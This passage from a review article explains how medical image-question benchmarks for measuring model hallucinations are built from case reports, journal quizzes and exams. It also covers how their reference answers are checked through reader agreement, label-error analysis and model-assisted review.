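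Hospitals hold most of the same information, but assembling it is slow. For *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected unpublished cases from eight hospitals, with history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. They excluded cases that lacked essential images, closely resembled other cases or already had an explicit diagnosis in the records. This left 203 cases covering 42 common bone and joint diseases, and senior specialists still had to write out the diagnosis, treatment and reasoning for each.

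### What publication distorts

Journals prefer rare or puzzling cases, and a model can exploit this. When Wei and colleagues told models that a case involved a rare condition, Claude Sonnet 4 included the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions in 58.9% of the 180 rare cases, up from 52.2%. Five of the other six models also improved, by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points. A model that has learned to favor unusual diagnoses in published cases could gain the same advantage without the hint. In a clinic, where most symptoms have common causes, the same tendency would produce false alarms.

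Normal images are scarce, as they are in teaching archives. This is a serious gap for a hallucination benchmark because an image without disease is the clearest test of whether a model invents one. The few that appear tend to show a patient after treatment. Wei and colleagues screened out images that revealed a patient's recovery because they could give away the diagnosis, which makes sense for a diagnostic benchmark but removes images that a hallucination benchmark needs.

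The figures also differ from hospital images. An author picks one slice from the several hundred in a CT scan, crops it around the lesion and often adds an arrow. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), who built the *PMC-VQA* question set from journal figures, acknowledge that such choices make their items simpler than clinical practice. Arrows, labels and patient histories can also give the answer away, which makes an item useless as a test of image reading.

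Finally, case reports leave out many normal results to save space. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) turns PubMed case reports into simulated oral examinations without images. Clinicians filled gaps in the cases from general medical knowledge, and if a model requests a standard blood test that the report doesn't mention, the system returns a normal value. These additions keep the simulation running, but they may not be true of the patient. A hallucination benchmark that treated them as facts could penalize a model for contradicting an invented finding.

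### From article to item

The following case is invented. A 34-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness. She is known to have an angiomyolipoma, a benign kidney tumour. An X-ray shows a right pneumothorax, a CT scan shows cysts in both lungs, and a biopsy confirms lymphangioleiomyomatosis (LAM), a rare lung disease that mainly affects women. Her doctors drain the air and start her on a drug called sirolimus. Their open-access report has one figure with four panels and this caption:

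"(A) Chest X-ray at presentation showing right pneumothorax (arrow). (B) CT showing multiple thin-walled cysts, consistent with LAM. (C) Lung biopsy, HMB-45 stain. (D) Chest X-ray after drainage."

The builder first has to find case reports. Most large collections start from PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of biomedical articles run by the US National Library of Medicine. Its open-access subset had 4.4 million articles in June 2022, according to *BiomedCLIP* (2023). Each article comes as a package that a program can search for figures and captions.

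Many of these figures show charts or laboratory results rather than patients, and some end up in benchmarks. The sample items in *Med-CMR*, a benchmark for complex medical reasoning, include a gel from a genetic test, a Western blot (a laboratory test for proteins) and liver tissue from an animal experiment. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, used an image classifier to filter out such material, keeping a figure only if at least 75% of its panels were medical images. The LAM figure would be kept, since all four of its panels are medical images.

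Next, a detection program draws a box around each panel so that the builder can cut the figure up. Training such a program requires many figures with known panel boundaries. *Open-PMC-18M* (2025) obtains them by generating 500,000 artificial compound figures. The resulting detector produced 18 million panel-caption pairs from real articles.

Another program splits the caption at the letters A to D and assigns each part to a panel. Errors at this step are especially harmful. If the program swaps A and D, it pairs the X-ray taken after drainage with the words "right pneumothorax". A model that correctly reports no pneumothorax then loses the point, and a model that hallucinates one gains it. *MedMax* (2024), a training set for biomedical models, avoids this risk by discarding entries in which one caption belongs to several panels.

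The builder then removes the diagnosis from the vignette, the short history given to the model. Deleting the disease's name is not enough, as the LAM case shows.

| Clue in the article | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Lymphangioleiomyomatosis", "LAM" | Remove | Gives the answer |
| Sirolimus | Remove | The doctors chose it because of the diagnosis |
| Biopsy panel | Leave out | Pathologists use this stain to confirm LAM |
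| X-ray after drainage | Leave out | Reveals the outcome of treatment |
| Kidney tumour | Depends on the question | A real clue, but it suggests LAM without the CT scan |

Wei and colleagues had GPT-5 remove interpretations from the captions while keeping details such as the type of scan and the body part. Three medical students then compared each case with the original article and flagged it if the text contained the diagnosis, a caption described findings, or an image came from after the diagnosis. A case was excluded if at least two students flagged it. Their agreement was substantial but imperfect (an average kappa of 0.68), probably because it is often debatable whether a clue reveals too much. Two senior physicians made the final check, and either could reject a case. Of the 2,867 cases collected, 625 remained.

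A question should be answerable from the image shown with it. Suppose the builder shows only the CT panel from a case of lymphangioleiomyomatosis (LAM) and asks for the diagnosis. Several diseases cause thin-walled lung cysts, so a careful answer would list a few possibilities, but the answer key contains only LAM. Asking "Which abnormality does this CT scan show?", with "thin-walled cysts" as the reference answer, tests image reading better.

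The wrong options need as much care here as in questions made from hospital reports. Pneumothorax is a poor choice because the woman had one, and some of the air may still be visible on the CT scan. Pleural effusion is risky because the caption doesn't rule it out. The builder needs either to choose a finding that the article explicitly excludes or to have a radiologist look at the panel.

Checking licences first can prevent wasted work, because free access to an article doesn't by itself include permission to redistribute its figures. Chen and colleagues matched each figure to PMC's licence records and accepted five types of Creative Commons licence. They left out licences that forbid sharing adapted versions, which is sensible because a cropped panel with a new caption may count as an adaptation. Two of the five accepted licences prohibit commercial use, so a company might not be able to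 use every item. An article's licence may also not cover figures reprinted from another publisher.

### PMC-VQA and the large figure collections

PMC-VQA was an early attempt to do this at scale. Zhang and colleagues started from PMC-OA, a collection of 1.6 million image-caption pairs from PMC's open-access articles. The compound figures and captions in PMC-OA had been split, but Zhang and colleagues used 381,000 pairs from before the split to keep the images varied. A model therefore has to find the right panel before it can answer some of the questions, such as how many jets of blood leak through a heart valve in "images B-E".

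Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT each caption, without the image, and asked it to write five questions with four options each. This yielded about 1.5 million questions. They first removed those that a language model could answer without the image, leaving 848,433. Then they trained a classifier on 1,752 hand-labelled examples to remove questions that could be answered only from the caption, such as "How many patients were classified into the middle stage?" The classifier was correct on 81.8% of another 440 examples. The final dataset has 226,946 questions on 149,075 images.

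A classifier that is wrong almost a fifth of the time will miss many bad questions, so Zhang and colleagues also checked a test set of 2,000 questions by hand. They checked whether each question could be answered from its image, whether the wrong options were plausible and whether the image was good enough. They estimated that more than 80% of the questions they examined were good enough to keep. If the unchecked questions are of similar quality, up to about 45,000 questions in the full dataset could fail the same checks.

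Even on the checked set, GPT-4 agreed with the answer key on only 89.3% of the questions when it received the original captions instead of the images. ChatGPT had written the questions from those same captions, so the disagreements on the other 10.7% must come from mistakes by GPT-4, flaws in the questions or both.

One of the sample questions in Zhang and colleagues' paper is clearly flawed. It asks which arteries appear in the top and bottom images. The caption identifies them as the left circumflex artery (LCX) and the right coronary artery (RCA), but the reference answer is "LAD and RCA", which replaces the LCX with a different artery. None of the four options gives the correct pair in the correct order. A model that read the image perfectly would still have to choose a false statement, and would probably appear to have hallucinated under accuracy scoring.

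Later collections are much larger. *BiomedCLIP* gathered 15 million figure-caption pairs from more than three million articles, then split figures and added passages from the articles to reach 46 million image-text pairs. *BIOMEDICA* (2025) has 24 million pairs. ROCO, an earlier collection restricted to radiology, had 217,000. Researchers built these collections mainly to train models, so a new benchmark may include figures that a model was trained on. Benchmark builders can reduce this risk by using only recent reports.

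### PMC-MI-Bench

PMC-MI-Bench, which Chen and colleagues introduced in November 2025, is far smaller and had much closer human review. It tests whether models can combine evidence from several panels of a figure, and comes with a training set, PMC-MI, made by the same method.

A language model first summarizes the passages in the article that discuss the figure and adds medical background. A VLM describes each panel. The language model then writes a question and answer from this text, and edits the accompanying context so that it doesn't reveal the answer. The reference answers can contain hallucinations, because the VLM may describe something that isn't in the panel. When medical reviewers rated 140 outputs from the different steps, the panel descriptions had the lowest score for correctness, 4.3 out of 5. ReXVQA avoided the risk of false image descriptions by giving GPT-4o only the radiology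 reports.

The final human check is therefore very important. Three medical reviewers independently examined every candidate item for agreement with the source, correctness of the answer, clarity of the question and suitability of the format. Chen and colleagues kept an item only if none of the three found a fault, and discarded faulty items instead of repairing them. If each reviewer independently noticed 70% of the faulty items, only 2.7% of them would get past all three. The real share is probably higher because reviewers tend to miss the same faults, especially if the article itself is wrong or vague.

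The reviewers rejected only 2 of the 300 candidates, which is surprisingly few given that a second review confirmed errors in 8 of 100 final answers sampled from the training set. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5.5 had rewritten those answers and the reviewers used a different procedure. Still, the low rejection rate may mean that the 300 candidates were unusually good or that the reviewers were lenient.

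Chen and colleagues also compared the source articles of the 298 remaining items with those of their training data. They found 117 training records from the same articles and deleted them, which left the benchmark intact. Comparing articles is safer than comparing images, since two panels from one article can look different and still come from the same patient. However, the check covers only the model that Chen and colleagues trained, and other developers may have trained on the same articles.

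PMC-MI-Bench would need changes to become a hallucination benchmark. Of its 298 items, 49 have no image and another 50 ask only where one panel is relative to another. That leaves 199 about the medical content of images. All but the 50 multiple-choice items use free-text answers, which Chen and colleagues score mainly by how similar their meaning is to the reference answer. An answer that puts a tumour in the wrong lung can be very similar to the reference and still be false. Their own model got 48 of the 50 multiple-choice items right, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9%.

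### Journal quizzes and examinations

Some published cases are already written as questions. The *NEJM* Image Challenge shows an image with a short question and five options. The *JAMA* Clinical Challenge, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, presents a patient's history with an image and asks for the diagnosis or the best next step. Experts have already written the options and explained the answer, so the benchmark builder can skip several of the steps above. Graders can also use the explanations to find false statements in the reasoning behind correct answers, as Jin and colleagues did with 207 *NEJM* quizzes.

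Questions about the next step are less useful for measuring hallucination, because a model can describe the image correctly and still choose the wrong treatment.

The larger obstacle is copyright. The publishers of *NEJM* and *JAMA* own the rights to these quizzes, and free access to a quiz doesn't include permission to repost it. Without permission, a benchmark builder can publish scores and a list of the quizzes used, but not the images and questions. Other researchers then have to collect the same material before they can check the answer key or test a new model.

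Examinations offer standardized questions with official answers. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists sit to qualify as specialists. Of 363 exam papers from 2023 to 2026, 116 contained images, and these yielded 286 image questions, each with five options. Exams also provide human scores under real conditions. Candidates averaged 70.1% on the 252 questions for which their responses were available. GPT-5.6, the best of the nine models tested, reached 77.8%.

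Not all of these questions require interpreting a medical image. Pokrywka and colleagues judged that 140 depend mainly on the image, 131 need both image and text, and 15 need only the text. The images include tables, graphs and explanatory diagrams. Only 102 questions contain material classed as medical images, such as scans, microscope slides and clinical photographs, and another 95 contain traces such as ECGs.

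The format can also make a wrong answer hard to interpret. One question shows a head CT scan and asks which statement about the condition is false. Four options correctly describe an epidural haematoma, a bleed between the skull and the brain's outer lining, while the fifth gives the cause of a different kind of bleed. A model that chooses wrongly may have misread the scan, got a medical fact wrong or failed to account for the word "false". Counting all these errors as hallucinations would overstate the model's hallucination rate.

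Official answers can go out of date as well. Pokrywka and colleagues removed questions that the Polish examination centre had marked as invalid or no longer consistent with current knowledge. Wang and colleagues used text questions from Chinese medical examinations alongside their hospital cases, and had experts revise the answers to match current guidelines.

The Polish centre publishes its exam papers online, but that doesn't establish who may redistribute them. Pokrywka and colleagues note that they did not write the questions and that they use them only for research evaluation. A company would have to clarify the rights before including the questions in a commercial product.

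### Hallucination benchmarks built on case reports

*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at AAAI 2026, uses real case reports to provoke hallucinations, but it contains no images. It tests language models on 4,695 text samples of two kinds. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote medical conversations to include misleading claims. For the second, Gemini left summaries of published case reports unchanged and wrote questions that contain a trap. The summaries come from PMC-Patients, a collection of more than 160,000 summaries drawn from PMC articles.

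In one example, the report describes a 45-year-old man with blood in his urine and a history of cancer of the oesophagus. The question asks for the tumour's "CRHI" and how it should guide treatment. No such index exists, so a good answer would point this out. Gemini also wrote a list of criteria for judging each answer, and 60 physicians helped review the samples and criteria. A model judge, DeepSeek-R1, then decided which criteria each answer met.

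Lu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of criteria that a model fails. On the case reports, the rate ranged from 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.4% for Qwen3. Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, and DeepSeek-R1, which had a rate of 36.0%, judged its own answers.

The rate also includes some failures that are not hallucinations. In the CRHI example, one of the three criteria requires the answer to discuss the patient's kidney function. A model that correctly rejects the invented index but doesn't mention the kidneys fails that criterion only because of an omission.

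MedReaMM has the opposite limitation. It uses images from case reports, but its main scores cover only the diagnosis. Wei and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade models' descriptions of 100 images, but it graded how well the models identified and interpreted the main features, not how often they invented findings. Published figures do appear indirectly in image-based hallucination benchmarks. For example, Cao and Peng took some of Multi-Med's material from PathVQA, whose pathology images come from textbooks and an online library. But those items lack the patient histories and expert discussions that make case reports valuable.

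Someone could add images to MHB's case reports from the original articles, but they would have to recheck the answer criteria. Many of the questions work because the information needed to answer them is missing from the text. For a question about a PET scan that isn't in the summary, the correct response is that no result is available. But the article's figures may include that scan, and a model that saw them and described the scan accurately would fail the criterion.

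## Checking that the reference answers are right

Reference answers can come from a biopsy, a radiologist's report or a program that searched the report for keywords, and any of these can be wrong. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that describes the image correctly is marked wrong and appears to hallucinate. How often this happens depends on where the answers came from and who checked them.

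### What a reference answer rests on

In medical research, the reference standard is the evidence used to decide whether a test result is right. *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, a primer, lists tissue examination, follow-up, a different type of scan and the patient's later outcome as possible standards. It describes labels from novices, or from software that read the reports, as weak. Medical VQA benchmarks take their reference answers from sources that vary in strength.

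| Source of the answer | What it can justify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, surgery or follow-up | Which disease the patient had | The image may not show it |
| Agreement among experts who read the image | What the image shows | Several experts can miss the same faint finding |
| One radiologist's report | What that radiologist saw and thought worth writing down | Omissions, and reliance on earlier scans |
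| Labels that software extracted from reports | Rough patterns over thousands of patients | Misread denials and doubts |
| Text that a model generated | A draft for someone to check | It may contain hallucinations |

The ranking of sources depends on the question. A biopsy outranks a radiologist's opinion on which disease a patient had, but not on what an X-ray shows. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* uses CT reports as the reference standard for injured patients and compares both radiologists' X-ray reports and an AI program's output with them. This is a sound way to learn how many injuries are missed on X-rays. But CT reports would make a poor answer key for a hallucination benchmark, because a CT scan can reveal a thin pneumothorax that doesn't show on the X-ray. A model that correctly reported no visible pneumothorax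 would be marked wrong.

Researchers can avoid this by keeping two reference answers for each case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of growths on the surface of the eye, three specialists agreed on an assessment from the records and images before anyone linked the biopsy results to the cases. The study treats agreement with the biopsy and with the specialists as separate outcomes. A benchmark builder with both could use the biopsy for questions about the diagnosis and the specialists' assessment for questions about what is visible.

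Even surgery and tissue samples can produce wrong reference answers. Doctors have traditionally confirmed endometriosis, in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere, by operating and sometimes examining a sample. *The problem with the 'truth'* argues that the field has no clear gold standard because both methods have known limits. If a surgeon misses a lesion that an MRI scan shows, a benchmark that takes its answers from the surgeon's notes will count a model's correct description of the lesion as a hallucination.

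Many datasets use more than one standard to establish their reference answers. *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* gives an example where pathology reports settle the surgical cases and two radiologists agree on the rest. That is sensible, but surgeons tend to operate on the more suspicious lesions, so the most reliable answers may belong to the easiest images. Recording the source of each answer would let readers compare scores on the two groups. Researchers have often not explained their choice of standard. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* found that 93 of 186 cancer-imaging studies used a definitive standard such as tissue, but only five gave a reason for the standard they chose.

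### Two radiologists and the public labels

Many chest X-ray benchmarks use labels from near the bottom of the table. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert get theirs from the same program, which searches each report for 14 common findings. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two board-certified radiologists check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. When the radiologists disagreed with a label, they proposed another. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection.

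| Label | MIMIC-CXR, first radiologist | MIMIC-CXR, second radiologist | CheXpert, first radiologist | CheXpert, second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
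| All six | 51.7% | 59.1% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

These figures don't mean that 40% or 50% of all the labels are wrong, because the sample has equal numbers of each label. In practice, the most common label is "no finding", on which the radiologists mostly agreed with the program. Agreement rises to about 69% and 73% when the six labels are weighted by their frequency in the larger MIMIC-CXR subset that Rafferty and Rajan used for other experiments.

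The lung cancer row also understates how accurate the original labels are, because neither collection has a lung cancer label. Rafferty and Rajan treated "lung lesion" as lung cancer, on a consultant radiologist's advice, so an auditor who saw a harmless nodule could reject the cancer even though the original label was right. Pneumonia and pneumothorax did almost as badly, though their labels didn't have this mismatch.

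One defence of the labels is that the radiologist who wrote the report knew more than the auditors did, having seen the patient's history and often earlier scans. Good evidence supports part of this. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for the same 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had produced one set by majority vote, using only the images. Another radiologist had produced the other from the summary section of the reports, without seeing the images. The two sets agreed poorly, with an average kappa between 0.31 and 0.43 depending on how Jain and colleagues counted uncertain findings.

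In 65 of the studies, the report's reader recorded a pleural effusion that the panel didn't see, and in 49 the same happened with pulmonary oedema. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed many of them to missing context. The reports' writers had seen the earlier X-ray and often described an effusion as "decreased" or "trace residual", but the panel had only a single image and no reason to record one. The instructions also caused some of the disagreement. The report's reader had to mark only the most specific finding and leave broader categories blank, so agreement on the broad category "enlarged cardiomediastinum" was close to zero.

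But this defends the reports, while the answer keys come from the labels. When Rafferty and Rajan read the reports behind the disputed CheXpert labels, 64 of 70 supported an auditor against the label. For MIMIC-CXR they count 61 of 71, although their categories add up to 74. In one case, the scan was done to look for pneumonia and the radiologist found nothing to suggest it, but the program recorded pneumonia anyway, which the patient's history can't justify.

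A report can be right about the patient and still supply the wrong reference answer. If an effusion is recognisable only by comparison with yesterday's X-ray, "yes" is the wrong answer to "Is there an effusion?" for a model that receives only today's X-ray.

### How wrong answers distort a hallucination rate

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items, 100 of which have the wrong reference answer, and a model answers 5% of items incorrectly. On the 900 items with correct reference answers, it makes 45 errors, all scored as errors. On the other 100, it gives 95 correct answers, which are scored as errors, and five incorrect answers, which match the reference and are scored as correct. The measured error rate is therefore 14%, and 95 of the 140 counted errors (68%) are correct answers marked wrong.

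In general, if *e* is the share of wrong reference answers and *m* is the model's true error rate, the counted error rate is

*m*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *m*).

With *e* fixed at 10%, better models get less and less credit for being better.

| True error rate | Counted error rate | Share of counted errors that are label mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 5% | 14% | 68% |
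| 1% | 10.8% | 92% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% |

If a developer cuts a model's error rate from 5% to 1%, the model's score improves by only 3.2 points. Nearly all of the remaining "hallucinations" are correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the reference answers.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured label errors in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs whose 50,000 validation images other researchers had since relabelled from scratch. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones are wrong. Among the images that one common classifier got wrong, 28% were mislabelled. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that an earlier model had failed, so its builders unintentionally selected for bad labels. On the half of it that comes from ImageNet, 51% of the best model's errors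 were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer.

A low error rate in the answer key gives limited protection. In CIFAR-10, an easier set of small photographs, only 0.8% of the labels disagree with the most common human answer. But the best classifiers miss so few of the correctly labelled images that about half of the images left in Guo's strictest tests were mislabelled (7 of 13 in one case).

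The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the key, which is often false. In Guo's tests, the typical ImageNet classifier gave the same wrong answer as the key on 47% of the mislabelled images. Rescoring the best model on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images against only the objects actually present raised its accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 26% of its former errors were now marked correct and 13% of its former successes were marked wrong. An overall score can therefore be about right even when much of the list of errors behind it is wrong, which is a serious problem for anyone studying the hallucinations themselves.

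Errors in the reference answers can also favour the wrong model if that model makes the same errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. Larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. The rankings held at the existing error rates, but on ImageNet a small classifier would have overtaken a larger one if the share of mislabelled images had risen by 6%. Similarly, a medical VLM that misses the same findings as the hospital reports could outscore one that reads the images more carefully.

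For a hallucination benchmark, the direction of label errors matters as much as their number. If the reference answer is "no effusion" but the image shows one, a model that reports the effusion appears to have invented it, which inflates the count of invented findings. The opposite error makes a correct model appear to have missed a finding instead. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, the panel saw an enlarged heart in 101 studies that the report's reader had labelled negative, so a model that reported all of them would be scored as hallucinating 101 times.

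Rafferty and Rajan's audit provides less evidence about reference errors that make models appear to invent findings. Five of their six labels claim that a disease is present, so most of the errors they found would make models appear to miss findings instead. Their "no finding" rows are the most relevant. The radiologists rejected 15% to 25% of those labels, most often because they saw an enlarged heart or an effusion. A builder with a small budget who wants to count invented findings should have clinicians check the "no" answers first.

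### Two readers, working separately

Two clinicians should read each item, because one misses too much. Cecil and Freedman (2026) saw this with text in *Beyond Majority Vote*. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers looked for errors in chatbots' answers to health questions, and more than one reader checked each of 1,741 sections containing claims. The readers agreed unanimously on 77% of these sections but unanimously found an error in only six. Medical experts later reviewed 834 sections that were suspect because of a reader, a model or a deliberately planted error, and judged that most contained errors.

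The readers should work independently and not see the draft answer until they have given their own. When a lung base is murky, "Is this a small left effusion?" invites a yes in a way that "What do you see?" does not. Blind reading takes longer, and it can't reveal whether the question is badly worded. To solve the wording problem, a second stage shows readers the draft after they have committed to an answer, and they comment on it and may revise. The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study similarly judged each section before reading the earlier comments and revising their judgement.

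Some builders check much less. For *3D-RAD* (2025), a set of questions on three-dimensional scans, eight graduate students with medical knowledge compared a sample of question-answer pairs with the clinical reports and flagged 53 as inconsistent. The builders deleted a flagged pair only if it also scored below 3 out of 5, either on average or on any one of five qualities such as clarity and language. A well-written pair that contradicted the report could therefore stay in. Checking against the report also can't catch errors in the report itself, just as Fu and colleagues' audit of MedBenchAgent couldn't catch errors in the annotations.

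Studies of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina, have developed careful procedures for resolving disagreements between readers. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image independently. If they still disagreed after each had graded it three times, a separate senior specialist determined the answer.

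A majority vote among three readers is quicker than adjudication, but it loses subtle findings. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compares the majority vote of three retina specialists with the grade they reached after adjudication. The two agreed very well (a weighted kappa of 0.91), yet the vote missed 11.9% of the cases that adjudication put at moderate or worse. In a vote, two specialists who overlooked a tiny haemorrhage outnumber the one who saw it, while adjudication gives them a reason to look again.

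Planting known errors also helps builders measure how often the readers themselves are wrong. Guo had one person judge 200 images from the other half of ImageNet-Hard, mixed with control images whose correct labels Guo already knew. The annotator found wrong labels on 41% of the images that could be decided, but missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among the controls. Correcting for that miss rate raises the estimated share of wrong labels to 57%, although with so few controls the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

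Controls with no planted errors matter too, because suspicious readers may find errors that aren't there. In *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists looked for errors in altered radiology reports. Two of them read each report, and neither knew how many errors it contained. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three errors.

Readers can check only a sample of the answers in most large benchmarks. If they find no errors in 100 random items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That is tolerable when models err on a fifth of the items, but not when the best models err on 2%.

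### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa measures how much better two readers agree than they would by chance. Suppose two radiologists each judge whether 100 reference answers are right.

| | Second reader: right | Second reader: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: right | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| First reader: wrong | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.88. Since both pass most answers, they would often agree even if they were guessing. The chance that both say "right" is 0.87 × 0.85 = 0.74, and the chance that both say "wrong" is 0.13 × 0.15 = 0.02, which makes 0.76 in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

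(0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50.

If each reader had instead rejected half of the answers, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Kappa therefore depends on how common errors are, and it can be low even when readers usually agree. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts reviewed 114 suspicious sections. Both experts found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on 22, so they agreed 81% of the time. But 89% of their individual judgements were "error", so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also works with more than two readers, was only 0.05.

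With so few error-free sections, the sample couldn't show whether those experts could tell good sections from bad ones, so it isn't evidence that they were guessing. Reporting only "81% agreement" or only "alpha 0.05" is misleading, so it is better to publish the counts. In the invented example, the most useful fact for an editor is that 20 answers were rejected by at least one reader and only 8 of those by both.

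### Models as first readers

Clinicians' time is scarce, so one option is to have a model flag suspicious answers for clinicians to settle. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* for MedCalc-Bench, a text benchmark in which models calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the values for the benchmark's answer key, and scripts had computed the scores from those values.

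First, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each of the 1,047 test labels five times, with access to web search and the record of how GPT-4 and the scripts had produced the label. Ye and colleagues counted a label as a likely error only if at least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful problem, and 279 labels (26.6%) met this threshold. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another a script had counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no answer, such as one that asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

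Next, Gemini recalculated the scores without access to the original labels. At least 27.3% of the labels differed from the new result by more than 5% or belonged to questions that Gemini classified as unanswerable. The two estimates are close, but the same model produced both, so if it misapplied a scoring rule, both would be skewed in the same way.

Three physicians then answered 50 of the most disputed items, one physician per item, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched Gemini's on 37 items and the original labels on 10. These were the worst cases, so the original labels are right far more often overall than 10 times in 50. The physicians' answers also differed from Gemini's on 13 items, which is a good reason not to let a model replace an answer key unsupervised.

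Against the original labels, four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4%. Ye and colleagues estimate that these labels understated such models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Their comparison of the original and corrected labels covers the 887 items on which Gemini's runs mostly agreed, which are probably easier than the rest.

Models are less dependable for checking image labels. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for mislabelled photographs and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. They found 47% of the wrong labels in a random sample of ImageNet images, but on another benchmark, ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 or so that a human annotator had found. Checking only the labels an algorithm flags also misses errors. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed errors in 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels this way, about half the share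 that the later relabelling found, although the two projects defined errors somewhat differently.

Items that a model flags are thus worth checking, but the lack of a flag is poor evidence that an item is correct. The 2018 retinopathy study allowed for this by having specialists re-grade both the images on which the algorithm and the human grader disagreed about whether the disease was at least moderate and random samples of those on which they agreed. The random samples reveal errors that the human and the algorithm share.

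### Delete, correct or mark as unanswerable

Readers need a third choice besides "right" and "wrong", because some questions have more than one defensible answer. CareQA-Vision is a benchmark of Spanish entrance exam questions for medical and nursing residencies. In *Aloe-Vision*, Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn some of its multiple-choice questions into open ones, which can have several valid answers once the options are gone. Four medical experts graded a model's answers to 108 of these open questions and could also mark a question "ambiguous". The researchers removed the three questions that at least two experts had marked, leaving 105.

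The share of ambiguous questions the rule removes depends on how many experts see each question, which varied from two to four. Suppose each expert independently notices an ambiguity 60% of the time. With two experts, both must notice it, so the rule removes 36% of the ambiguous questions. With four, any two are enough, so it removes 82%. Giving every question the same number of readers would fix this. The experts also had the official answer in front of them, which makes it harder to think of an alternative. Guasch-Martí and colleagues call the agreement among the experts moderate (an alpha of 0.796), but that figure measures their agreement in grading the model's answers, not whether they found the same questions ambiguous.

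Deleting a faulty item is safer than correcting it, since a correction can introduce a new error. PMC-MI-Bench excludes any item that at least one of three reviewers faulted. But deletion removes difficult and unusual cases most often, which is a problem for a benchmark with only ten questions on a rare disease. Northcutt and colleagues corrected a label when most of five reviewers agreed on the replacement, and removed the item when they didn't. Of the 2,916 errors they confirmed in ImageNet, 1,428 had an agreed replacement, so deleting every faulty item would have removed about twice as many images.

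When the supplied information isn't enough to answer a question, Ye and colleagues recommend a third option, keeping the question and changing the reference answer to "N/A". This is most useful for a hallucination benchmark, because an unanswerable question directly tests whether a model will make up an answer. The instructions must allow models to decline, because otherwise the item penalizes them for answering as instructed.

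Correcting a benchmark also creates a new version of it. For *MuVAM* (2021), medical imaging experts went through VQA-RAD item by item, found incorrect question-answer pairs and built a corrected dataset. Many researchers still use the original, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Builders who correct a benchmark should number the new version and report results on both. They should also choose which items to check without looking at which ones a favoured model got wrong. If they re-examine only that model's errors, the corrections can raise its score but never lower it.

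### When competent experts disagree

More checking won't settle every disagreement. Rafferty and Rajan's two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images in each collection, mostly over subtle findings. In nearly all of these cases, one radiologist accepted the label while the other saw no abnormality or couldn't make out the finding. Cecil and Freedman compared medical experts, who relied on their training, with professional fact-checkers, who relied on published sources, and the two groups disagreed on 27% of the sections.

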